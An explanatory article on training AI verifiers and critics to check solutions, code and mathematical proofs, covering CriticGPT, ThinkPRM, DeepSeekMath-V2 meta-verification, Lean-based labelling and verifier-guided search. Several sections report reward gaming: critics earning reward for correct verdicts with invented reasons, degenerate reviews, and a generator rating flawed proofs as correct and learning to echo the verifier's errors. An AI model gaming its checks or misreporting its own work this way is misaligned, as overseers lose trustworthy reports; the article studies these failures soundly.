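| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

The models improved partly because they now finish their reviews and state a verdict. A better instruction would also have achieved some of the improvement. The untrained 14-billion-weight model scored 77.7 when told to look for the first wrong step before giving its verdict.

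For comparison, the team trained scoring verifiers from the same base models on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat them by up to 8 points on ProcessBench with about 1% of the labels. That percentage counts only the 8,000 labels that survived filtering, but the filter also needed human labels to reject the other reviews. The scoring verifiers also had to learn to check mathematics from their labels, while the reasoning models could already do this and needed the examples mostly to do it reliably.

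ThinkPRM was trained on mathematics, but its advantage over the scoring verifier extended to other subjects. The answers it chose were correct more often, by 8 percentage points on 86 graduate-level physics questions (about seven questions) and by 4.5 points on 200 programming tasks (about nine tasks). Training on 65,000 reviews instead of 1,000 further improved its results in mathematics but lowered them somewhat in other subjects.

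Writing out reviews again takes more computation. ThinkPRM's reviews usually run to between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, so judging 32 candidate solutions takes roughly 32,000 to 160,000 tokens, whereas a scoring verifier writes none. However, a developer can use more computation for checking when accuracy matters. Averaging four reviews per step raised the smallest ThinkPRM's results by more than five points when it guided a search through partial solutions. With the larger model, averaging eight reviews was hardly better than averaging four. Liu and colleagues conclude that generative verifiers generally perform better but need more computation to run and are harder to train, so scoring verifiers are the better choice when computation is limited.

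Khalifa and colleagues also describe two weaknesses of ThinkPRM. Its scores bunch near 0 and 1, so they are a poor guide to how sure one should be. Once it has marked one step as incorrect, it is also more likely to mark the following steps as incorrect.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

A critique can also help a human judge, since confirming a flaw takes less effort than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a model to imitate critiques that people had written of summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the objection in the critique was that the kingdom is part of a video game.

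Human labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or with eight critiques written by a model. With the critiques, they listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

This alone could mean that the labellers were accepting false criticisms. To find out, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. The people who wrote these summaries also judged the criticisms, and considered 71% valid when the labellers had help and 73% when they didn't. The model therefore helped labellers find more real flaws without noticeably increasing the share of false criticisms.

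### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code, again at OpenAI. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model trained mostly on bugs that people had inserted on purpose. The training had four stages:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug and described the bug as if reviewing somebody else's work. The instructions were to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
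2. The same contractor compared several critiques of the altered code and rated them.
3. A reward model learned to predict the ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Two raters may well disagree about which critique of a program is better if nobody knows what is wrong with the program. Inserting bugs gives raters a known bug to compare the critiques with, and contractors agreed more often when they had a description of one. Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse in automatic tests.

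The researchers then had contractors compare CriticGPT's critiques with critiques by human reviewers, without telling them which was which. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The second figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT had trained mainly on inserted bugs, but it covers only bugs that a person had already caught.

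#### Bugs caught and bugs invented

CriticGPT reported nonexistent or trivial problems much more often than human reviewers did. It did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call the rate "quite high". In one sample, a program had to block access to files outside the folder "/safedir", and it tried to do this by checking whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would pass the check. It also made the weak objection that opening files only for reading was a potential vulnerability.

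The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include a false one. To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 critiques of each program and selected the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + λ × number of passages criticised.

Suppose one critique flags three passages and scores 2.0, while another flags five and scores 1.7. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.3 and 2.2, so the shorter critique scores higher overall. With λ = 0.2, they are 2.6 and 2.7, so the longer one does. By changing λ, a developer can choose how many false alarms to accept without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required a separate training run for each.

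Having a person edit CriticGPT's critiques also reduced false alarms. Contractors mostly kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that these human-model teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and invented fewer problems than the model alone. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques about as often.

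These results rest largely on raters' opinions of the critiques. McAleese and colleagues also ran a test with an objective answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early critic did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect the comparison was unfair to the critic, which had only one attempt to find the bug, while ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce the solutions. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that critiques people prefer also help them make better decisions.

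### Rewarding critics for better revisions

Human ratings are expensive, so several teams instead test whether the generator does better after reading the critique. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for programming. A generator writes code, the critic comments on it, the generator revises it, and a separate program runs the revised code in a protected environment. The result determines the critic's reward, so nobody has to write or grade a critique.

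Many tasks have no tests to run. For these, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) samples several critiques of the same response and several revisions for each critique. A judge compares each revision with the original, and the critic's reward depends on how often the revisions win. If four of five essay revisions based on one critique beat the original, that critique gets a higher reward than one that led to two wins. Using several revisions reduces the effect of chance in any single revision.

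This kind of reward can make a critic too conservative. When *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a critic using only the generator's first and second attempts, the critic encouraged the generator to leave its answers alone. A calculation suggests why such a critic might earn more reward. Suppose the generator is right on 80 problems out of 100. A critic that objects to everything might lead it to fix 6 of the 20 wrong answers but spoil 8 of the right ones, leaving 78 right, whereas a critic that never objects would keep all 80. *Critique-RL* concludes that such indirect rewards are not enough to train a good critic, and it splits the training into two stages.

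*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to help detect sarcasm in pairs of images and text. The critic is rewarded for giving high scores to correct answers and low scores to incorrect ones, so a critic that always approves loses reward on every wrong answer. It receives additional reward if its feedback leads a fixed second model to a verifiably better answer, and feedback that changes nothing counts as neutral.

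It is also hard to tell whether the critique caused the improvement, since a generator may do better simply by having another try. Saunders and colleagues had already tested for this by comparing revisions made with and without a critique. Critiques helped large models only when the researchers selected the best of several, and choosing the best of eight revisions made without a critique may have worked better. For this reason, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) scores the whole sequence of original response, critique and revision instead of basing rewards on the final response. It also trains the critic and the generator in turn, because feedback that suits a weak generator may be of little use to a better one.

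### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

A verifier can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, as in a review by QwQ-32B-Preview that Khalifa and colleagues print. The problem describes a four-sided figure in which two opposite angles add up to 270°. The faulty solution discusses placing all four corners on a circle, which would require those angles to add up to 180°, and suggests that the problem may contain a mistake. The review correctly rejects the solution and points out that a length given there as 9 should be 12. But it also suggests that the problem may be wrong. The given numbers are consistent and lead to a circle with a diameter of √130, or about 11.4, so someone who relied on the review would look for a mistake in the problem that isn't there.

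Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no guess is right half the time, so critiques selected for training only because their verdicts are correct are often poor. Suppose a model properly checks 50 solutions out of 100 and guesses on the other 50. It will judge the first 50 correctly, along with about 25 of the rest. A filter that keeps every correct verdict will then keep about 75 critiques, a third of which are based on guesses.

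As a remedy, the DeepMind team showed Gemini a solution with the right answer while it wrote the training critiques, so that it could compare that solution with the one it was critiquing and locate the error. The verifier was not given these reference solutions. Its best-of-N results were significantly better than when it was trained on critiques written without them.

ThinkPRM's filter instead requires a correct verdict on every step. When Khalifa and colleagues trained the same small model on both kinds of data, 65,000 reviews selected by step verdicts produced a substantially better verifier than 128,000 selected by final verdict alone. A review of a flawed solution passes the stricter filter only if it identifies the step with the error. But a review of a correct solution passes if it approves every step, even if the model checked nothing, and nearly half of ThinkPRM's 1,000 training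 examples concerned correct solutions. A review may also correctly reject a step but give a mistaken reason. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that some spurious reviews may remain.

Rewarding a critic for successful revisions does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the critic tells the generator that step 3 is wrong because the baker sold 42 rolls. That reason is false, but the generator might still redo the subtraction, get 32 and correct its working, and the critic would be rewarded.

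The two OpenAI studies tested the explanation more directly, by asking people whether a critique had identified a planted flaw. This makes it much harder for a checker to get credit for a lucky verdict, but it works only for known flaws. The studies also found that detecting a flaw and explaining it are partly separate skills. Saunders and colleagues saw signs that a model could recognise a bad answer without being able to say what was wrong with it, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. McAleese and colleagues found that critics could also identify bugs that a scoring network missed. They trained such networks to detect whether a program had been tampered with. In the tenth of cases where the largest network was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

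The harm from a false explanation depends on how it is used. Best-of-N uses only the score, so a wrong reason does no immediate harm if the verdict is right. But a false critique may mislead a person or a generator that acts on it. For proofs, where assessing an objection often takes expert judgement, developers have trained a second verifier to grade the first one's critique, a method they call meta-verification.

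## How is a verifier trained for proofs that have no answer to check?

A problem that asks for a proof already states its conclusion. If the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, every attempt ends with "so the sum is even", and a grader can't tell whether the proof is valid by comparing that line with an answer key. For example, an attempt might read, "An odd number has the form 2*k* + 1. Adding two of them gives (2*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) = 4*k* + 2, which is even." The conclusion is true and the algebra is correct, but using the same *k* twice covers only the case where the two numbers are equal, so the argument doesn't apply to 3 + 5.

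Open problems don't even have a reference solution to compare with. A few can be solved by finding an object that a program can test, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the vast majority require a proof of a general statement. People then have to read the proof. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument in a companion paper published the same day, according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), but few machine-written proofs will get that much attention.

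Training a model to get final answers right doesn't teach it to check proofs either. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on problems with known answers. Its accuracy on similar problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. But the share of proofs in which it labelled every step correctly rose only from 48.2% to 48.3%, and its scores fell on four other tests of verification.

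### Learning to grade from experts

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier that needs neither a final answer nor a reference solution. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
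- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and then gives a score on the same scale. If *s* is the experts' score and *s′* is the verifier's, the reward is

*R*_score = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

A review in the wrong format gets no reward. If the experts give the odd-number proof a score of 0, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for also scoring it 0, a reward of 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and no reward for calling it complete.

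This reward does not depend on the list of faults. A verifier could falsely object that 2*k* + 1 is not always odd, fail to mention the real mistake, give the proof 0 and still receive full reward. Shao and colleagues recognised that training could therefore produce a verifier that scores flawed proofs correctly but invents its reasons.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, had a related problem when they rewarded a verifier only for the right verdict, valid or invalid. Early in training, their models tended to accept proofs in short reviews that diagnosed nothing, and a standard training rule reinforced these reviews more than long ones. Garbled reviews were also rewarded if they ended in the right verdict, and once they appeared, the model could break down within five to ten training steps. The team rebalanced the rule and had a second model reject garbled reviews. This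 stabilised training, and the largest verifier's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-graded proofs. However, the second model checked only whether a review read normally, so a fluent review with an invented fault would still pass.

### Checking the criticism

DeepSeek's remedy was the meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's review. It judges whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. To train it, experts graded a set of reviews as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier earned reward for matching those grades. Shao and colleagues then continued training the verifier with the reward

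*R*_V = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta,

where *R*_format is 1 for a correctly formatted review and 0 otherwise, and *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, a false objection that the meta-verifier grades 0 earns nothing, even if the score is right. The verifier also learned to do meta-verification itself, so one model could do both jobs.

The average quality of the verifier's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also supplied the reward, so some of the improvement may come from reviews that the meta-verifier rates more highly but that are no more accurate.

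*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test. Its meta-verifier compared each review with an expert's analysis of the same proof, which is a much easier task, and agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. A verifier trained with the meta-verifier's grades rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for one trained only on verdicts. Both accepted about the same share of valid proofs. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the gain is fewer than five proofs.

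The same team used 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level to measure how often a correct verdict comes with a poor explanation. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its review also had to match the experts' account of what was wrong. It therefore gave incorrect or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections.

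### Rewarding a generator that admits its faults

Once the verifier was trained, its scores could serve as rewards for a proof generator. But when Shao and colleagues prompted the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based the reward on the assessment as well as the proof.

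The generator writes a proof and then reviews it in the verifier's format, ending with its own score *s′*. The verifier gives the proof a score *s* and also grades the self-review as a meta-verifier would. If the format is correct, the reward is

*R* = 0.76 *s* + 0.24 (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) *R*_meta.

Suppose the proof omits a detail and the verifier scores it 0.5. If the generator's self-review points out the omission, scores the proof 0.5 and receives full marks, the generator's reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.62. If the self-review rates the proof as perfect and receives 0, the reward is just the first term, 0.38. The other rewards below use the same formula.

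| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Grade for the self-review | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault that the verifier has found than for hiding it. Repairing the fault raises the reward further, from 0.62 to 1, so the generator has an incentive to look for faults before it submits the proof.

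However, the formula counts only the faults that the verifier detects. If the verifier misses a fatal error and scores the proof 1, a generator that reports the error and scores its own proof 0 receives a reward of 0.76, while one that rates the proof as perfect can receive 1. Training thus teaches the generator to predict the verifier's scores, including the wrong ones.

The self-review reward may not be essential. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models with a reward largely copied from DeepSeek's, but removed the self-review term by setting its weight to 0 and the other weight to 1. Their system still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It used separate verification runs to find faults, so it depended less on the generator's assessment of its own work.

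### Labelling harder proofs without experts

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs new labelled examples to keep up. Expert labelling becomes slower at the same time. Shao and colleagues first had the verifier suggest possible faults for experts to review, then automated the whole process:

1. The verifier writes several independent reviews of a proof.
2. For each review that reports a fault, the model writes several meta-verifications. The review counts as valid if most of them confirm the fault.
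3. If enough valid reviews agree on the lowest score that any review gave, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives, it receives 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Running the verifier several times helps when it finds an error only occasionally. If each review has a 20% chance of finding the error and the chances are independent, at least one of eight reviews will find it 83% of the time. Meta-verification then filters out false alarms.

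In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements but don't give an agreement rate. The main danger is that every review misses an error in a proof. The procedure then labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

Moshkov and colleagues found a proof of this kind. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. Three versions of Nemotron reviewed the proof eight times each, and all 24 reviews gave it full marks.

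Yang and colleagues used people to check labels produced by models. Three models made a total of five judgements on each proof, and the team kept only proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from each batch, and the team discarded the whole batch if the checkers disagreed with the models too often. Only 18 of 30 batches passed, so unanimous models were often not reliable enough on their own. In the accepted batches, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels. The checking took less than 100 hours, while labelling every proof by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 hours or more.

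Selecting difficult proofs for labelling can also unbalance the data, because most of them are wrong. When Kong and colleagues added more such proofs to the training set, their verifier rejected 79.8% of invalid proofs but accepted only 56.8% of valid ones. They had the original generators repair faulty proofs using the experts' corrections, and added the repaired versions as valid examples. With these included, the verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of invalid ones.

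### Competition results and who graded them

For its hardest tests, DeepSeek used the final model as both generator and verifier. The search started with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 reviews of each proof, for a total of 4,096 reviews. In each later round, the model revised each of the 64 highest-scoring proofs eight times, using a different review each time, which produced 512 new proofs. If every revision also received 64 reviews, one round would take 32,768 reviews. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 reviews or after 16 rounds.

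Human experts graded some of the results that Shao and colleagues report, but DeepSeek's own verifier graded others.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, a gold-level score | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems solved, with partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate competition | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
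| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half, close to it on the harder half | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems, one attempt at a time | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek's verifier |
| Shortlisted problems for IMO 2024 | Scores rose with more rounds of self-revision | DeepSeek's verifier |

The competition scores are strong evidence that the system can write valid proofs, although they were not official results. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its generator to satisfy the verifier that graded all three models. The expert grades apply to the whole search, so they don't show how much of the success came from the training method and how much from the very large number of attempts and reviews.

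At IMO 2026, model judges could be compared directly with official graders. Moshkov and colleagues entered a system based on three Nemotron models, which generated about 2.3 billion tokens and used about 4,800 GPU hours. The official graders gave it 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. The system's own verifier estimated about 32, as did a separate jury of models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8). Both gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each.

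Nemotron's search accepted a proof only if all 16 reviews gave it full marks. In a later analysis of 300 proofs, using the three-model jury's grades as the standard, this rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. The team preferred this trade-off because accepting an incorrect proof ends the search, while rejecting a correct one only prolongs it.

### Grading with and without a reference solution

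Olympiad organisers usually write a reference solution and a marking scheme, which are the closest thing a proof has to an answer key. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models depend on them. People planted errors in solutions to six problems from the 2025 United States olympiad, making 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement on a scale that penalises larger disagreements more, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

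Agreement between two human experts was 0.76. With the reference solution and marking scheme, every model stayed below 0.70. Without them, the best model reached 0.53, because it had to work out the solution as well as grade the attempt. The test set is small, but *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also suggests that a reference solution helps. Cheap models given one matched the most advanced models at deciding whether a proof passed, while earlier work without one had found cheap models about 10% less accurate.

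Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in proofs, then fine-tuned a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on the results. The model's agreement with the correct grades rose from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had a reference solution, but only from −0.11 to 0.06 when it didn't. The synthetic examples therefore did little to teach it to grade without a reference, which a verifier for open problems has to do. This may be partly because the models in this experiment answered without reasoning at length first.

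### Formal proofs and the translation problem

Proofs written for a formal checker such as Lean don't need a learned judge, and formal systems can compete with informal ones on olympiad problems. Shao and colleagues report that ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with formal proofs, the same number as DeepSeekMath-V2.

But Lean checks the formal statement, which may differ from what a mathematician meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". (A compact set of real numbers is closed and bounded, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends.) One plausible translation omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the theorem false. Another reverses the order of two conditions. Under the original theorem, there is a single point where the function is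 at least as high as everywhere else. The reversed version requires only that, for each point, there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is always true because each point is as high as itself, so Lean could certify a proof that shows nothing about maxima.

A translator can also turn a wrong argument into a right one, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a small mistake kept the Lean version from compiling, and an automatic repair loop fixed it despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A translator could do the same to the odd-number proof by writing 2*k* + 1 and 2*m* + 1. Lean would accept the result, and the student would not learn about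 the mistake.

Formal checking also requires suitable definitions, so *FrontierMath Erdős* can include only conjectures that can be stated with Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics, or with short additional definitions. Formal and informal checking are both in use. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI published Lean certificates for all ten open problems that its model Astra worked on, but that about half of a later set of 722 manuscripts were unverified at release. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, writes, verifies and revises proofs in ordinary language. Human assessors had to judge its solutions to ten research lemmas with unpublished proofs, and a majority of the assessors accepted six.

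### Using Lean to label ordinary proofs

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues combine the two approaches by using Lean only to produce training labels. A Claude model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean code works. Lean then finds the first step that fails. The steps before it are labelled correct, and that step and all later ones are labelled incorrect. A second model call tries to separate mathematical errors from coding errors, and the team keeps a failed proof only if its first error seems mathematical. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human labelling.

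The resulting verifier reads only ordinary language. The team compared it with a verifier trained from the same Qwen base model for the same number of updates, but on PRM800K's human labels. Each test below has its own measure of accuracy, and higher is better.

| Training data | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 74.3 |
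| PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 83.0 |
| LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench comes from the same process as the training data, so the other tests are better evidence. The Lean-based labels worked better on olympiad-level proofs, while the human labels worked better on ProcessBench, whose shorter solutions resemble those in PRM800K. The team did not compare Lean's labels with a model judge's labels on the same proofs, so the advantage on olympiad-level proofs may come partly from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels.

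The labels are also less exact than Lean itself. Claude Opus 5 reviewed samples of flagged steps without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two most common classes of mathematical error. The team believes most of these steps were correct but were flagged because their Lean versions failed for formal reasons.

The practical gain is still modest. When the LeanPRM verifier chose among 16 olympiad proofs, its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

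## How are verifiers used to choose answers and to train models?

Best-of-N, used to test LeanPRM's verifier, fails whenever the verifier gives one bad solution a very high score. Voting reduces that risk because it also considers how many solutions agree.

Weighted voting works like majority voting but adds up the verifier's scores instead of counting solutions:

1. The generator writes *N* complete solutions.
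2. The verifier scores each one.
3. A program adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer.
4. The answer with the highest total wins.

Suppose a generator writes six solutions to the baker's problem. Three contain the mistake 72 − 40 = 36 and give the answer 9. Two are correct and give 8. The last leaves out the rolls the baker sold, divides 72 by 4 and gives 18, but the verifier does not detect the omission.

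| Answer | Verifier's scores | Votes | Total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.7, 0.8 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Majority voting picks 9, best-of-N picks 18, and weighted voting picks the correct answer, 8.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the scores are accurate probabilities, an answer's share of the total score estimates how likely a correct solution from this generator is to give that answer. In the example, the share for 8 is 1.5/3.05, or 49%. Real scores are less accurate, and a common wrong answer can still get the highest total. Ten solutions with the same wrong answer that score 0.2 each have a total of 2.0, which is more than the 1.6 from two correct solutions that score 0.8 each.

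### Searching one step at a time

Voting and best-of-N can't help if none of the finished solutions is right. A verifier that scores steps can intervene earlier, while the generator is still writing. The usual method is beam search:

1. The generator writes several candidates for the next step.
2. The verifier scores each resulting partial solution.
3. A program keeps the few with the highest scores and drops the rest.
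4. The generator continues each remaining partial solution in several ways, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

However, a correct step doesn't always bring the solution closer to an answer. Suppose the generator has worked out that the baker made 72 rolls and sold 40, and it now proposes three candidates for the next step. The verifier gives "72 − 40 = 36" a score of 0.10, "72 − 40 = 32" a score of 0.95, and "So there were 72 rolls, and 40 were sold" a score of 0.98. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate will choose the restatement, and it may do the same again at the next step.

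Fadeeva and colleagues therefore add a second score, *Q*, which estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. They trained the network that predicts *Q* on ten continuations of each partial solution. If *Q* is 0.9 after the correct subtraction and 0.7 after the restatement, multiplying the two scores gives 0.86 and 0.69, so the subtraction scores higher.

Beam search also tends to exploit the verifier's errors. As with best-of-N, the verifier has more chances to overrate a candidate when there are more of them. In tests on 100 problems from each benchmark, beam search on step scores got worse on OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) and ScienceQA (school science) as the search grew, but remained competitive on MATH, the source of the verifier's training problems.

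### Accepting steps at random

To make the search less dependent on the highest score, Fadeeva and colleagues accept steps at random, with better steps more likely to pass. For each step, the generator proposes one candidate, and a program accepts it with probability

*w* = (*V* × *Q*)^α,

where *V* is the verifier's score for the step and α sets how strongly the scores influence the choice. After a rejection, the generator proposes another candidate. If the program rejects five in a row, it draws one of them at random, with chances proportional to *w*/(1 − *w*). The generator writes five complete solutions in this way, and a majority vote decides the answer.

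With α = 1, the program would accept the correct subtraction 86% of the time and the restatement 69% of the time. With α = 10, the probabilities fall to about 21% and 2%. The program then favors the subtraction much more strongly but still sometimes accepts the restatement, which keeps the five solutions varied.

The researchers compared this method with others on two mathematics benchmarks and three covering science, common sense and logic. The generator was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, and the verifier had 7 billion. Accuracy is the average over the five benchmarks, and computation is an estimate for one MATH problem.

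| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written per problem | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 47.9% | 587 | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 solutions | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Weighted vote, 25 solutions | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Weighted vote, 25 deliberately varied solutions | 60.6% | 14,655 | 249 |
| Beam search on *V* | 46.0% | 19,837 | 339 |
| Beam search on *Q* | 58.7% | 12,337 | 211 |
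| Beam search on *Q*, then majority vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 217 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which repeatedly resamples a set of partial solutions | 57.5% | 15,045 | 288 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

Compared with writing a single solution, beam search guided by a verifier's step scores raised accuracy on MATH from 70.6% to 77.4% but lowered it on ScienceQA from 56.0% to 44.8%. It also produced 34 times as many tokens. A verifier trained on mathematics can therefore reduce accuracy when it guides a search in another subject.

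The new method beat the best alternative by 2.4 points, but this lead may be slightly inflated because the team chose the best of four values of α on the same benchmarks. Accuracy was only 59.5% with α = 1, but α = 5 and α = 20 also beat every alternative. The mathematical argument for the method is less secure than these results, because it guarantees the intended probabilities only when the program accepts a proposal, and at α = 1 the program rejected all five proposals in about 46% of steps.

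Most of the computation goes into the verifier, which is much larger than the generator. With the same computation, plain majority voting could use about 160 solutions instead of 25. But going from 5 solutions to 25 raised majority voting's accuracy by only 3.2 points, so the extra solutions might not close the gap with the verifier.

### Turning step scores into training rewards

Voting and search leave the generator unchanged, so every new problem requires the same extra computation. Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's scores to change the generator. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

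For each problem, the generator writes a group of solutions, 64 in the main experiment. The algorithm gives every token a credit, called an advantage, that depends on how the solution containing it compares with the others in the group. Training makes tokens with positive credit more probable and tokens with negative credit less probable. It also limits the size of each update and penalises the generator for moving too far from a reference model.

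With outcome supervision, solution *i* receives one reward *r*ᵢ, and all its tokens get the same credit:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover all rewards in the group. With process supervision, a PRM scores every step of every solution. The algorithm normalises these scores in the same way, using the mean and standard deviation of all step scores in the group. A token's credit is then the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps.

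A group might contain two solutions to the baker's problem, a correct one and the flawed one whose errors cancel. Both end in 8, so an answer check gives each a reward of 1. Every credit is then zero, and the comparison gives the generator no training signal. If a PRM instead scores each correct step 1 and each wrong step 0, the eight scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A correct step then has a normalised score of 0.58 and a wrong one −1.73.

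| Step | Normalised score, flawed solution | Credit | Normalised score, correct solution | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | −2.31 | 0.58 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −2.89 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 3 | −1.73 | −3.46 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 4 | −1.73 | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The wrong subtraction in step 3 gets the most negative credit. Steps 1 and 2 of the flawed solution also get negative credit, although they are correct, because errors follow them. The same two steps get positive credit in the correct solution, which cancels some or all of this penalty.

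When Shao, Wang and colleagues trained a generator with 1.3 billion weights, step rewards worked better than outcome rewards on both GSM8K and MATH. Both kinds of reward came from learned verifiers, so the experiment doesn't show that step rewards work better than an exact check of the final answer under GRPO.

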